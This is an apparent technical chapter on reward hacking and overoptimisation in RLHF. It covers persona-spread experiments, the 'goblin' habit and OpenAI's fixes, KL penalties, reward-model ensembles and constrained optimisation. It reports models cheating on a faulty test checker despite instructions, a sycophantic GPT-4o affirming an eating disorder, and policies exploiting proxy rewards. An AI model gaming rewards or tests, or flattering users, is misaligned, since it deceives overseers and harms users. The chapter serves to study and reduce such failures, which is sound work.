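Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned copies of each model on replies containing the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each copy, and tested the copies under other prompts.

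| Model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" | Goblin rate with that prompt | Average rate with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 50.5% |

The habit stayed much more confined to the training prompt when that prompt was "Playful Mentor", with a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under the other prompts. This seems to count against a simple transfer from Nerdy training, since OpenAI's Nerdy prompt also describes a playful mentor, but the outcome depended on what the model had learned before. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblin replies without a system prompt and then repeated the training under more specific prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

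Creature words in general fine-tuning data could therefore have helped the Nerdy habit spread. The experiments can't establish that they did, because the models were small and learned by imitating replies full of goblins, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward that happened to favour such replies.

### Four fixes, none of them a floor

| Fix | Kind of restraint | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
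| Withdrawing the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | None on training; it removes the setting with the most mentions | The habit in other replies |
| Removing the reward signal that favoured creature words | A reward weight set to zero | Whatever the model has already learned |
| Filtering creature words out of the training data | A gate on single training examples | Creatures and other habits that the filter misses |
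| Adding an instruction to Codex's prompt | A request made when the model is used | The model's parameters |

Once the reward signal is removed, training no longer rewards mentions of goblins, but it doesn't penalize them either. The filter has the same limit because it only leaves out failing examples. It also has to distinguish irrelevant mentions of pigeons from relevant mentions of frogs, and OpenAI doesn't describe how it did so.

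GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees tested it in Codex and noticed the goblins, OpenAI added an instruction never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction is worded as a hard constraint, but only the model's tendency to follow instructions enforces it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, and gives no figure for how well the instruction works.

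Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest some caution about such instructions. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty checker, which accepted any test function the model wrote as long as it ran without an error. After training with a prompt for programmers, the model cheated in 49.8 per cent of replies under that prompt and 53.6 per cent under one that forbade cheating. An instruction not to mention pigeons is presumably easier to follow, but it also works against behaviour that training has reinforced.

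Zhao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty on the model's behaviour without a system prompt, which OpenAI does not report using. The penalty discourages changes to the model's default behaviour but leaves it free to change under the training prompt. In the goblin experiment with the helpful-assistant prompt, it cut the average rate under other prompts to 4.5 per cent for Qwen and 6.1 per cent for Llama, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. In the programming experiment, it cut cheating to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt tested, including the training prompt. That is desirable for cheating, but a developer who wants a playful style in one personality would have to check that the penalty doesn't remove the style there as well.

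### What outsiders could check

While the sycophantic GPT-4o was in use, anyone could test its replies. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item about the rollback, retells an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Such examples confirm the behaviour but do not show its cause. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions a change in the system prompt as a possible cause, whereas OpenAI's second, longer post points to training. Outsiders could not determine the cause without the reward weights and test results. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage, but the second post is still the company's own account.

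Outsiders noticed OpenAI's fix for the goblins before OpenAI explained the problem. The fix was an instruction in a file that OpenAI had posted on GitHub with Codex's open-source code, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April. The academic Ethan Mollick posted about it the same day, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). OpenAI published its explanation a day later. The file is good evidence that OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 to mention creatures where they weren't wanted, but it does not explain the cause.

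The percentages come from OpenAI's private records, and news reports such as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* repeat them without independent confirmation. Bogdanovici's blog post *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* lists what is missing, including absolute rates, confidence intervals and how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward, the fine-tuning data and users who imitate the model. The absolute rates matter most for judging the harm, because a rise of 175 per cent could mean going from 1 to 2.75 mentions per million replies, or from 1 to 2.75 per hundred.

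### Which floor would have caught the goblins?

OpenAI writes that the habit, unlike many faults, did not show up as a drop in an evaluation score or a jump in a training metric. A floor on general quality would probably have failed to detect it too. Suppose an irrelevant goblin lowers a reply's quality by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one reply in a thousand contains one. The mean quality then falls by 0.0001, far too little to bring it below the floor.

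A useful floor would have had to measure the habit itself, for example as the share of replies without irrelevant creatures. It would also have needed a separate figure for each personality, since a fault confined to 2.5 per cent of replies barely changes the overall average, and a large sample. If mentions rise from 1 to 2.75 per 10,000 replies, a test on 200 prompts, the number SAGA uses for its alarms, will most likely contain no goblins before or after the increase. In 100,000 replies, the expected count rises from 10 to 27.5, which is much easier to detect.

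That still requires someone to have thought of goblins. A broader check would compare how often each word appears in the old and new models' replies to the same prompts, and flag words that the new model uses much more often. Some increases would be harmless or intended, so a person or a judge would have to decide whether the flagged words fit the conversations.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) contains a rubric for that kind of judgement, written for experiments in which a model works octopuses into otherwise helpful answers. References that fit the topic do not count. A single octopus reference scores 3 or 4, and a score of 5 or more requires the theme to recur across several of the model's turns. Scores of 8 to 10 apply when the model keeps mentioning octopuses after the user returns to a normal tone or questions the references. The goblins were probably annoying because they kept recurring,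 which a judge would miss by scoring each reply separately. However, the judge needs to know which animal to look for.

OpenAI could also have run its comparison of replies with and without a given word on a sample before training. That might have exposed the Nerdy reward's preference. However, the reward was supposed to favour playful words, so someone would have had to look at a list of them and object to "goblin", which OpenAI calls potentially harmless and even charming in a single answer.

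The release rule of May 2025, in which OpenAI agreed to let personality problems block a launch, did not stop the habit either. GPT-5.1 came out half a year later. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI knew about the goblins and relied on the instruction. That seems a reasonable choice for a harmless quirk, but it means that in practice the rule allows the release of a model with a known fault and a patch.

*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people noticed the goblin habit only because it showed up as a single searchable noun. Rewards could also shift a model's formatting, its confidence or how it frames an ambiguous question, and a word search would miss these changes. The essay offers no data for its claim that such unnoticed spread is probably much more common. The GPT-4o update does support the narrower point that word searches can miss such changes, because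 sycophancy has no telltale word, and the testers who came closest to noticing it could say only that the model felt slightly off.

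## The KL penalty and the overoptimised reward model

Researchers have to measure true quality many times during training to find the point where a higher reward stops improving it, and human judgements are too expensive to collect in such numbers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people and produced the first systematic curves of overoptimisation. They also suggested that a KL penalty has little effect beyond that of stopping training earlier.

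### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for human judgement. They generated 100,000 comparisons by having a policy write two replies to each prompt and using the gold model's scores to pick the better one. They then used up to 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each smaller model served as the proxy reward for a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters. Scoring a reply with the gold model took little compute, so they could track both the proxy score and the gold score.

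"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares two ways of raising the proxy reward, PPO and best-of-n sampling. The KL penalty was switched off in all but one of the PPO experiments. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy writes n replies to a prompt, and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. The KL between the returned replies and ordinary ones is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n tested.

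One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n sampling with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned these answers.

| n | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
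| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy selected the right answer from ten replies but the tornado from a hundred, because it scored the tornado much higher. Results for single questions are noisy. The last row also shows a limit of the design, since the gold model rated the pothole above the sponge. A gold score measures agreement with a bigger network that also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the difference between the labels and what people want.

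### The fitted curves

Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. Let d be the square root of the KL from the starting policy, and let a gold score of zero be the starting policy's average. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the improvement fades and reverses. (The original names are α and β, but β already stands for the weight of the KL penalty.)

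With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold score for best-of-n sampling is 0.9 at d = 1. It peaks at d = 5 with 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5, drops to 1.6 at d = 8 and returns to zero at d = 10, where the selected replies are no better than the policy's ordinary ones. Under this formula, the gain always disappears at twice the distance of the peak. These values put the peak further out than best-of-n sampling can go in practice, since d = 5 means a KL of 25 and would take about 200 billion replies per prompt. With 60,000 replies, d is only 3.2.

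The decline is more gradual under the formula for reinforcement learning, where the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. That formula can't hold very close to the starting point, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000.

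Random error in the proxy would not by itself make the gold score peak and then fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. When we select for a high proxy score, half of each gain in that score is then a gain in quality, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those on which they trained the proxy. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length even where it no longer helps.

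Larger proxies delayed and softened the decline. In reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted proxies of all sizes, while the coefficient *b* shrank steadily as the proxy grew. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that number, the proxies predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons clearly raised it.

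A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. The study compared only these two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models. Gao and colleagues also warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow their curves.

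They also used the formula for reinforcement learning to estimate how much fresh comparisons would help. If developers retrain the proxy k times at equal distances along the way, the final gold score should increase by b × d × log k. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

### Why a KL penalty resembles early stopping

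Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty in one set of runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. Whatever the weight, the gold score depended only on the policy's distance from its starting point.

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a gold score that peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5. Without a penalty, the gold score rises through 1.68 at d = 3, reaches the peak, and falls to 0.79 by d = 10. If a penalty makes the policy settle at d = 3, its gold score stays at 1.68, exactly what a developer would have got by halting the unpenalised run at that point. A heavier penalty that holds the policy at d = 1.5 leaves it with 1.26. The right weight therefore depends on where the peak lies, and a developer can't tell that from the proxy score, which keeps rising.

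The penalty raised proxy scores at a given KL distance but did not measurably improve gold scores. A developer who watched only the proxy score would have thought the penalised policy was better.

This result may not generalise. Gao and colleagues saw signs that it was sensitive to the training settings, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's limit on each update also slows the drift from the starting policy, and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain. A KL penalty has a practical advantage over stopping training by hand, because it keeps limiting the drift when nobody is monitoring the run.

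KL is also a poor way to compare how much optimisation different methods have done. Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-n sampling only at a much higher KL. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. A KL limit that works for one algorithm can therefore be much too loose or too tight for another.

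### Rare faults and common ones

The exact solution of the penalised objective shows which faults the penalty holds back. Suppose a type of bad reply makes up a share p of the reference model's output and scores L points higher than everything else. The best policy produces it half the time when

L = β × log((1 − p) / p)

With β = 0.1, replies with a fault that the reference model produces once in a billion replies must score 2.1 reward points more than other replies to make up half the output. If the fault occurs in one reply in twenty, a lead of only 0.3 points is enough. The penalty is therefore much better at keeping out text that the reference model would hardly ever write than at containing an existing tendency to flatter or pad.

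Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good answers, so the KL penalty's protection against strange text is useful. But a large enough error in the reward can still outweigh the penalty.

### Unlimited reward close to the reference model

Some errors in the proxy reward might be so large that no weight on the KL penalty is high enough to offset them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when this can happen. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error, and examines how often the reference model's replies have extremely large errors.

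The answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which is the probability that the error exceeds a high level t. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential like e^(−t). In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential, for example as 1/t³.

The argument starts from a reference model whose rewards are heavy-tailed and average about zero. For any very high reward level t, we can change the policy so that replies scoring above t make up 10/t of its output, while the relative probabilities within each group, above and below t, stay the same. Each reply in the upper group scores more than t, so the mean reward rises by about 10 or more, however high t is.

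The KL divergence from the change is roughly the new share times the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. As t increases, the new share shrinks and the logarithm grows. With a tail of 1/t³, the logarithm grows so slowly that the divergence falls towards zero. With a tail of e^(−t), the logarithm grows in proportion to t, which cancels out the shrinking share.

| Level t | Share of replies above t in the new policy | KL if the tail is 1/t³ | KL if the tail is e^(−t) |
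|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The same construction gives a gain of any size, not just 10 points, with a KL as small as one likes. For heavy-tailed rewards, the penalised objective therefore has no maximum at any weight β, and the constant Z(x) in the exact solution is infinite.

The policy ends up with a huge proxy reward, but its mean true quality stays at the reference model's level. In the last row of the table, 99.999 per cent of the output follows practically the same distribution as before. The other 0.001 per cent could raise mean quality noticeably only if its quality were enormous, and the result assumes that quality is light-tailed.

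Kwa and colleagues extend the proof from abstract distributions to language models, using the fact that the reward depends only on the finished text. They prove that such policies exist but don't show that training will find them. If the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, the reference model produces a reply with a reward above one million once in 10^18 attempts, so an algorithm that learns from sampled replies would almost certainly never see one. A policy could still reach such replies in stages if replies with moderately extreme rewards resemble those with the most extreme rewards. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, in which case quality might also improve.

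The argument does not apply if the reward has an upper limit, such as one imposed by a reward cap. With rewards between 0 and 1, shifting 0.001 per cent of the output can add at most 0.00001 to the mean. The argument also fails if the errors are light-tailed. If these errors are independent of quality and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that the best policy's mean quality instead grows without limit as β is lowered towards zero.

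To find out which case is realistic, they examined the scores of two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. In both tests the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. We can learn little about one-in-a-billion replies from samples of this size, and the tests measured scores rather than errors. Still, the results give no reason to think that ordinary RLHF suffers from the heavy-tailed problem.

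Yet Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation with the same general kind of reward model. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors, though light-tailed, depend on quality. Suppose the reward model is accurate for very good and very bad replies but erratic for mediocre ones. Its errors can average zero at every level of quality, and the highest scores will still go to mediocre replies that it overrates by chance. A KL penalty doesn't separate these from good replies with equally high scores. Other explanations are possible, including heavier tails in OpenAI's unpublished reward models.

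### Scoring with several reward models

Developers can try to cancel out some of the errors in the reward by using an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same reply. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a weight times the variance, which measures how much the five models disagree.

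Suppose the five models score a garbled reply 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and a clear reply 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The garbled reply has the higher mean, 0.8 to 0.6, because one model badly overrates it. The clear reply has the higher minimum, 0.5 to 0.1. Subtracting 0.5 times the variance from each mean also puts the clear reply ahead, by 0.60 to 0.19.

The experiments copied the gold-model design with open models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion and a gold model of 7 billion. In some, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved on a single model's final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Of the ways to combine the ensemble's scores, only the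 plain mean still led to overoptimisation, and only with noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the variance penalty alone reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty needed a weight of 0.2, twenty times as high, and the final gold score was considerably lower. This fits the comparison with early stopping, since a weight high enough to prevent any decline can also keep the policy from reaching its best point.

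The main weakness of ensembles is that their members can make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the members sometimes all made similar errors. If all five models overrate long answers, neither the lowest score nor the variance reveals it. Ensembles generalised better when their members differed from the start of pretraining (the initial training on general text) than when they differed only in fine-tuning. The five models in the experiments by Coste and colleagues differed only in fine-tuning, so a more varied ensemble might have done better.

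An ensemble of reward models that differ in their pretraining takes a lot of computation, because each member must be pretrained separately. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs that need less. In some, the members share one network and differ only in a small set of added parameters. In others, developers average the parameters of several reward models into a single model. Members that share most of a network are presumably more likely to make the same errors.

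### Penalising unusual content instead of unusual wording

A KL penalty measures changes in the probability of words, which can be a poor guide to changes in meaning. If the reference model opens 1 per cent of its replies with "Certainly" and training makes the policy do so every time, that adds log 100, or 4.6, to the KL. If the reference model wrongly leaves out a crucial "not" in 10 per cent of cases and training makes the policy always leave it out, that adds only log 10, or 2.3, so the penalty for the false statement is half the penalty for the harmless habit.

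In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that keeping token probabilities close to the starting model's restricts useful changes along with harmful ones. Their results partly support this. They compared policies trained with a standard reward model, with and without a KL penalty, against a policy trained with their own reward model, InfoRM, and GPT-4 judged the replies. For Llama3-8B, the penalty improved the standard policy on prompts that test harmlessness, where hacking was common, cutting InfoRM's share of wins from 69.2 to 25.1 per cent. On prompts that ask for help, it made the standard policy worse, raising InfoRM's share from 40.5 to 63.1 per cent. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern, but with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B the penalty helped on both kinds of prompt.

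The alternative measures drift inside the reward model. InfoRM compresses each prompt and reply into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation. Its training keeps information that helps to predict people's preferences and discards the rest. Miao and colleagues compute these representations for replies from the starting model and record their average and spread. The penalty comes in at the next stage, when reinforcement learning trains the policy with the finished InfoRM as its reward. There they maximise the mean of

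reward − γ × distance of the reply's representation from that average

The distance is a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the usual spread in each direction. A reply 3 units from the average has a distance of 1 in a direction where replies typically vary by 3 units, and 6 where they vary by half a unit. If opening with "Certainly" has no bearing on preferences, it should hardly move the representation, so the policy could adopt the habit with almost no increase in the penalty.

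GPT-4 labelled replies as hacked for being overcautious, off-target, wordy or repetitive. Across four models, these replies lay much further from the average in InfoRM's latent space than normal replies did, which is the basis for the latent penalty. Distance was not a reliable sign of hacking in a standard reward model's representations. The next table compares the latent penalty with a KL penalty when both policies use InfoRM as the reward.

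| Model | Help prompts: wins / ties / losses for the latent penalty (%) | Harmlessness prompts: wins / ties / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4 / 20.8 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7 / 33.4 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 39.5 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 / 31.8 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 40.9 / 27.5 |

The latent penalty beats the KL penalty clearly on helpfulness prompts but only narrowly on harmlessness prompts, where there was more hacking to prevent. Its main benefit over KL thus seems to be that it leaves the model more room to improve, while giving roughly equal protection against hacking. These experiments had no gold model, and GPT-4 both judged quality and detected hacking, so a fault that GPT-4 mistakes for good quality would escape both checks.

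The latent penalty still has a fixed weight, and it has some of the same weaknesses. It does not penalise faults that are common in the starting model's replies, and it may penalise an excellent reply that is unlike anything the starting model writes. It also depends on the network that supplies the reward, so if InfoRM discards a feature that matters to readers, neither the reward nor the penalty will reflect it.

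### Does a cautious start make hacking worse?

All these penalties are based on the assumption that staying close to a trusted model is safer. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that caution in one stage of training can increase reward hacking in the next. Their first stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Its weight β works like the weight of a KL penalty, so a high β is the cautious setting. The second stage is online: the policy writes new replies and reward models score them.

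Sahoo and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B with β at 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each copy on school maths problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward. They measured true quality by the share of correct final answers. To measure hacking damage, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the difference over all steps where it was positive. The damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

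The result is suggestive at best. Three values fall into ascending order by chance one time in six, so the claimed statistical significance does not hold. The penalty weight in the online stage also increased with β, so the copies differed in both stages and the result can't be attributed specifically to the cautious start.

The measure of damage has a more serious problem. The difference was negative for most of the training, and it fell to minus three million in the run with the lowest β. A figure that large suggests that the measured accuracy at the start of that run was zero or nearly zero, so dividing by it inflated every later value. Almost any correct answer would then make the difference hugely negative, and the measure would show no damage even if the policy was exploiting its reward.

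The proposed mechanism has little support either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β narrows the range of replies a policy gives, which leaves it less room for real improvement in the online stage. But the measured entropy was almost the same in all three copies, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the proof in their appendix implies that entropy rises with β, which contradicts their argument. Copies trained with a higher β also wrote replies closer to the reward models' training data, contrary to the prediction. Of the measurements, only disagreement among the three reward models changed in the predicted direction, with a spread of 2.09 at the highest β and 1.80 at the lowest.

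The question is still reasonable, because staying close to a model from one stage does not guarantee anything about the errors of a reward model introduced in the next. Answering it would require several runs at each value of β, with the same online penalty in all of them, and a comparison of accuracy before and after.

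## When a penalty weight can and cannot replace a floor

Developers fix the weights of the KL, latent and variance penalties before training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight is often the wrong way to enforce a non-negotiable requirement. They write about deep learning in general, where a model may have to fit in a phone's memory or treat two groups of people equally. They argue that a suitable weight may not exist, that finding an acceptable one can take many training runs, and that developers can easily relax a requirement expressed as a weight without anyone noticing. For language models, the claim that no weight works is true of a floor on the quality of every reply, but mostly false of a floor on average quality.

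### A reply that no weight selects

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways.

| Reply | Proxy reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 |

A developer wants the highest proxy reward available from a reply with a quality of at least 0.6. The answer is B, because A fails the requirement and C has a lower reward. Now suppose the developer drops the floor and looks for the reply with the highest value of

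proxy reward + λ × quality

Reply A scores 1.0 whatever the weight λ is, B scores 0.5 + 0.6λ, and C scores 0.3 + λ. A scores highest when λ is below 0.7, and C scores highest when it is above. At exactly 0.7, A and C tie at 1.0 while B scores 0.92, so no value of λ makes B the highest-scoring reply.

On a graph of reward against quality, B lies below the straight line from A to C. At a quality of 0.6, B has a reward of 0.5 and the line is at 0.58. Maximizing a weighted sum never selects a point that lies below the line between two others, even if that point is the best one that meets the requirement.

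Ramirez and colleagues show the same thing with a continuous choice. Their problem is to minimise the loss cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit ε. The loss falls as x grows, so the answer is the largest x that the limit allows, arcsin(ε). With a limit of 0.6, the loss there is 0.8. The penalised version minimises

cos(x) + c × sin(x)

This sum forms an arch between 0 and π/2, so its lowest point is always at one end. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which easily meets the limit but has the highest possible loss. The theory of constrained optimisation does assign a weight to the right answer, 0.75 here. But with c = 0.75, the penalised loss at the right answer is 1.25, the highest value in the range, so minimising it doesn't find that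 answer.

A fixed weight can be justified when the loss and the requirement are both convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the developer knows the correct weight. Ramirez and colleagues point out that deep learning rarely meets either condition. Developers also can't easily check whether the trade-off curve has a dent at the level they need, because they would have to know the best trade-offs around that level, which is what they were trying to find.

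### Policies that mix replies

A language model assigns a probability to each reply, so its policy can be a mixture of replies. A policy that writes C 60 per cent of the time and A 40 per cent of the time has a mean quality of 0.6 and a mean reward of 0.58, higher than B's reward of 0.5. If the floor applies to average quality and is set at 0.6, the best policy is this mixture, which never writes B.

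Mixing also avoids the problem in the cosine example, as long as the policy can randomise and the limit applies to the average. If x is π/2 in 60 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, the sine averages 0.6 and the loss averages 0.4, half the loss at arcsin(0.6).

At a weight of 0.7, A and C tie, so the 60/40 mixture is one of the best policies, but so is every other mixture of the two, including one that always writes A. Adding a KL penalty leaves only one best policy. Suppose the reference model gives each of the three replies a probability of one third, and β is 0.1. The best policy then gives each reply a probability proportional to exp((reward + λ × quality) / 0.1).

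| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 62% | 15% | 23% | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 41% | 18% | 41% | 0.52 |
| 0.74 | 33% | 19% | 49% | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 22% | 18% | 60% | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 4% | 11% | 84% | 0.91 |

A weight of about 0.74 produces the policy in the third row, whose mean quality equals the average floor. No other policy that meets the floor has a higher net reward, which is the mean reward minus the KL penalty. This is because the third-row policy has the highest possible value of net reward plus 0.74 times mean quality. Any other policy that meets the floor has at least as much mean quality, so its net reward can't be higher. The same argument works for any weight whose best policy has mean quality exactly equal to the floor. With a KL penalty, such a weight exists for every floor between the mean quality at λ = 0 and the highest quality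 available, because mean quality rises smoothly as λ increases.

The policy meets the floor, yet a third of its replies are still A, which has a quality of zero. A higher weight makes A rarer but mostly replaces it with C. B's share never exceeds 19 per cent. It peaks at the weight where the mean quality equals B's quality of 0.6, and at higher weights C replaces it. A gate that rejects every reply with a quality below 0.6 would instead give a policy with 88 per cent B, 12 per cent C and no A.

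A suitable weight can match an average floor over a distribution of replies, but not a per-reply floor. To get closer to a per-reply floor, a developer would have to change what the weight multiplies. For instance, deducting one point from every reply that falls below 0.6 would cut A's share to 0.6 per cent.

An average floor is usually computed over prompts as well as replies, so a policy can satisfy it with excellent answers to common questions and garbled answers to rare ones. Similarly, a fault confined to OpenAI's Nerdy personality hardly changed the overall average.

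### Finding the weight by trial and error

Even when a suitable weight exists, a developer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50 per cent of its connections active. They penalised the share of active connections and searched for a weight that would bring that share within one percentage point of the limit. They began with one very low and one very high weight, then repeatedly tried a weight between the two whose results were closest to the limit. Each try required a full training run.

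| Run | Penalty weight | Active connections | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The search took seven runs, and the last one is still slightly over the limit, by half a point. Ramirez and colleagues also write that removing too many connections reduces performance, but these figures don't show that. The network with 25.3 per cent of its connections has the same training accuracy as the one with 84.5 per cent, probably because the task is so easy. The example is better evidence that the search takes many runs than that overshooting does harm.

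A second experiment does show a drawback of fixed weights. A simple classifier sorts 400 points into two classes, and the average probability that it assigns to one of them must be at least 70 per cent. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 weights from 0 to 100. The 14 lowest left the average between 50 and 54 per cent, while the six highest pushed it to 75 per cent or more. The result closest to the target, at a weight of 2.15, had an accuracy of 74 per cent. A method that adjusts the weight during training reached the target with an accuracy of 84 per cent and settled on a weight of about 1.83. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked, so the experiment shows only that a good weight is easy to miss.

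In language-model training, a weaker KL penalty can require a more precise penalty weight λ. Mean quality changes with λ at a rate equal to the variance of quality across replies divided by the KL coefficient β. In the example with replies A, B and C, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the policy switch abruptly from A to C as λ increases. Weights of 0.690, 0.704 and 0.720 then give mean qualities of 0.27, 0.60 and 0.88. The right weight also depends on the scale of the reward, so a weight that works with one reward model may be useless with another.

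### Calculating the weight before training

The search isn't always necessary. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates the weight in advance from replies written by the reference model. It uses duality, a branch of optimisation theory that pairs a constrained problem with the problem of choosing the right weights.

The constraint requires the policy's average safety score to exceed the reference model's average by a stated margin. This avoids setting an absolute threshold for scores that have no natural zero.

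Huang and colleagues show that, if at least one policy beats the margin with room to spare, some fixed weight turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with the same solution. That weight is the value of λ, zero or higher, that minimises

D(λ) = β × mean over prompts of log( mean over reference replies of exp((r + λ × h) / β) )

Here r is a reply's reward and h is its safety score minus the required average. The slope of D at any λ equals the mean of h under the best policy for that λ. If the slope is negative, the policy's average safety is below the required level and the weight is too low; if it is positive, average safety is above that level. At the lowest point of D, the policy meets the constraint exactly, unless it already meets it without any weight. For the three replies and a floor of 0.6, the lowest point is at λ ≈ 0.74, the weight in the table above.

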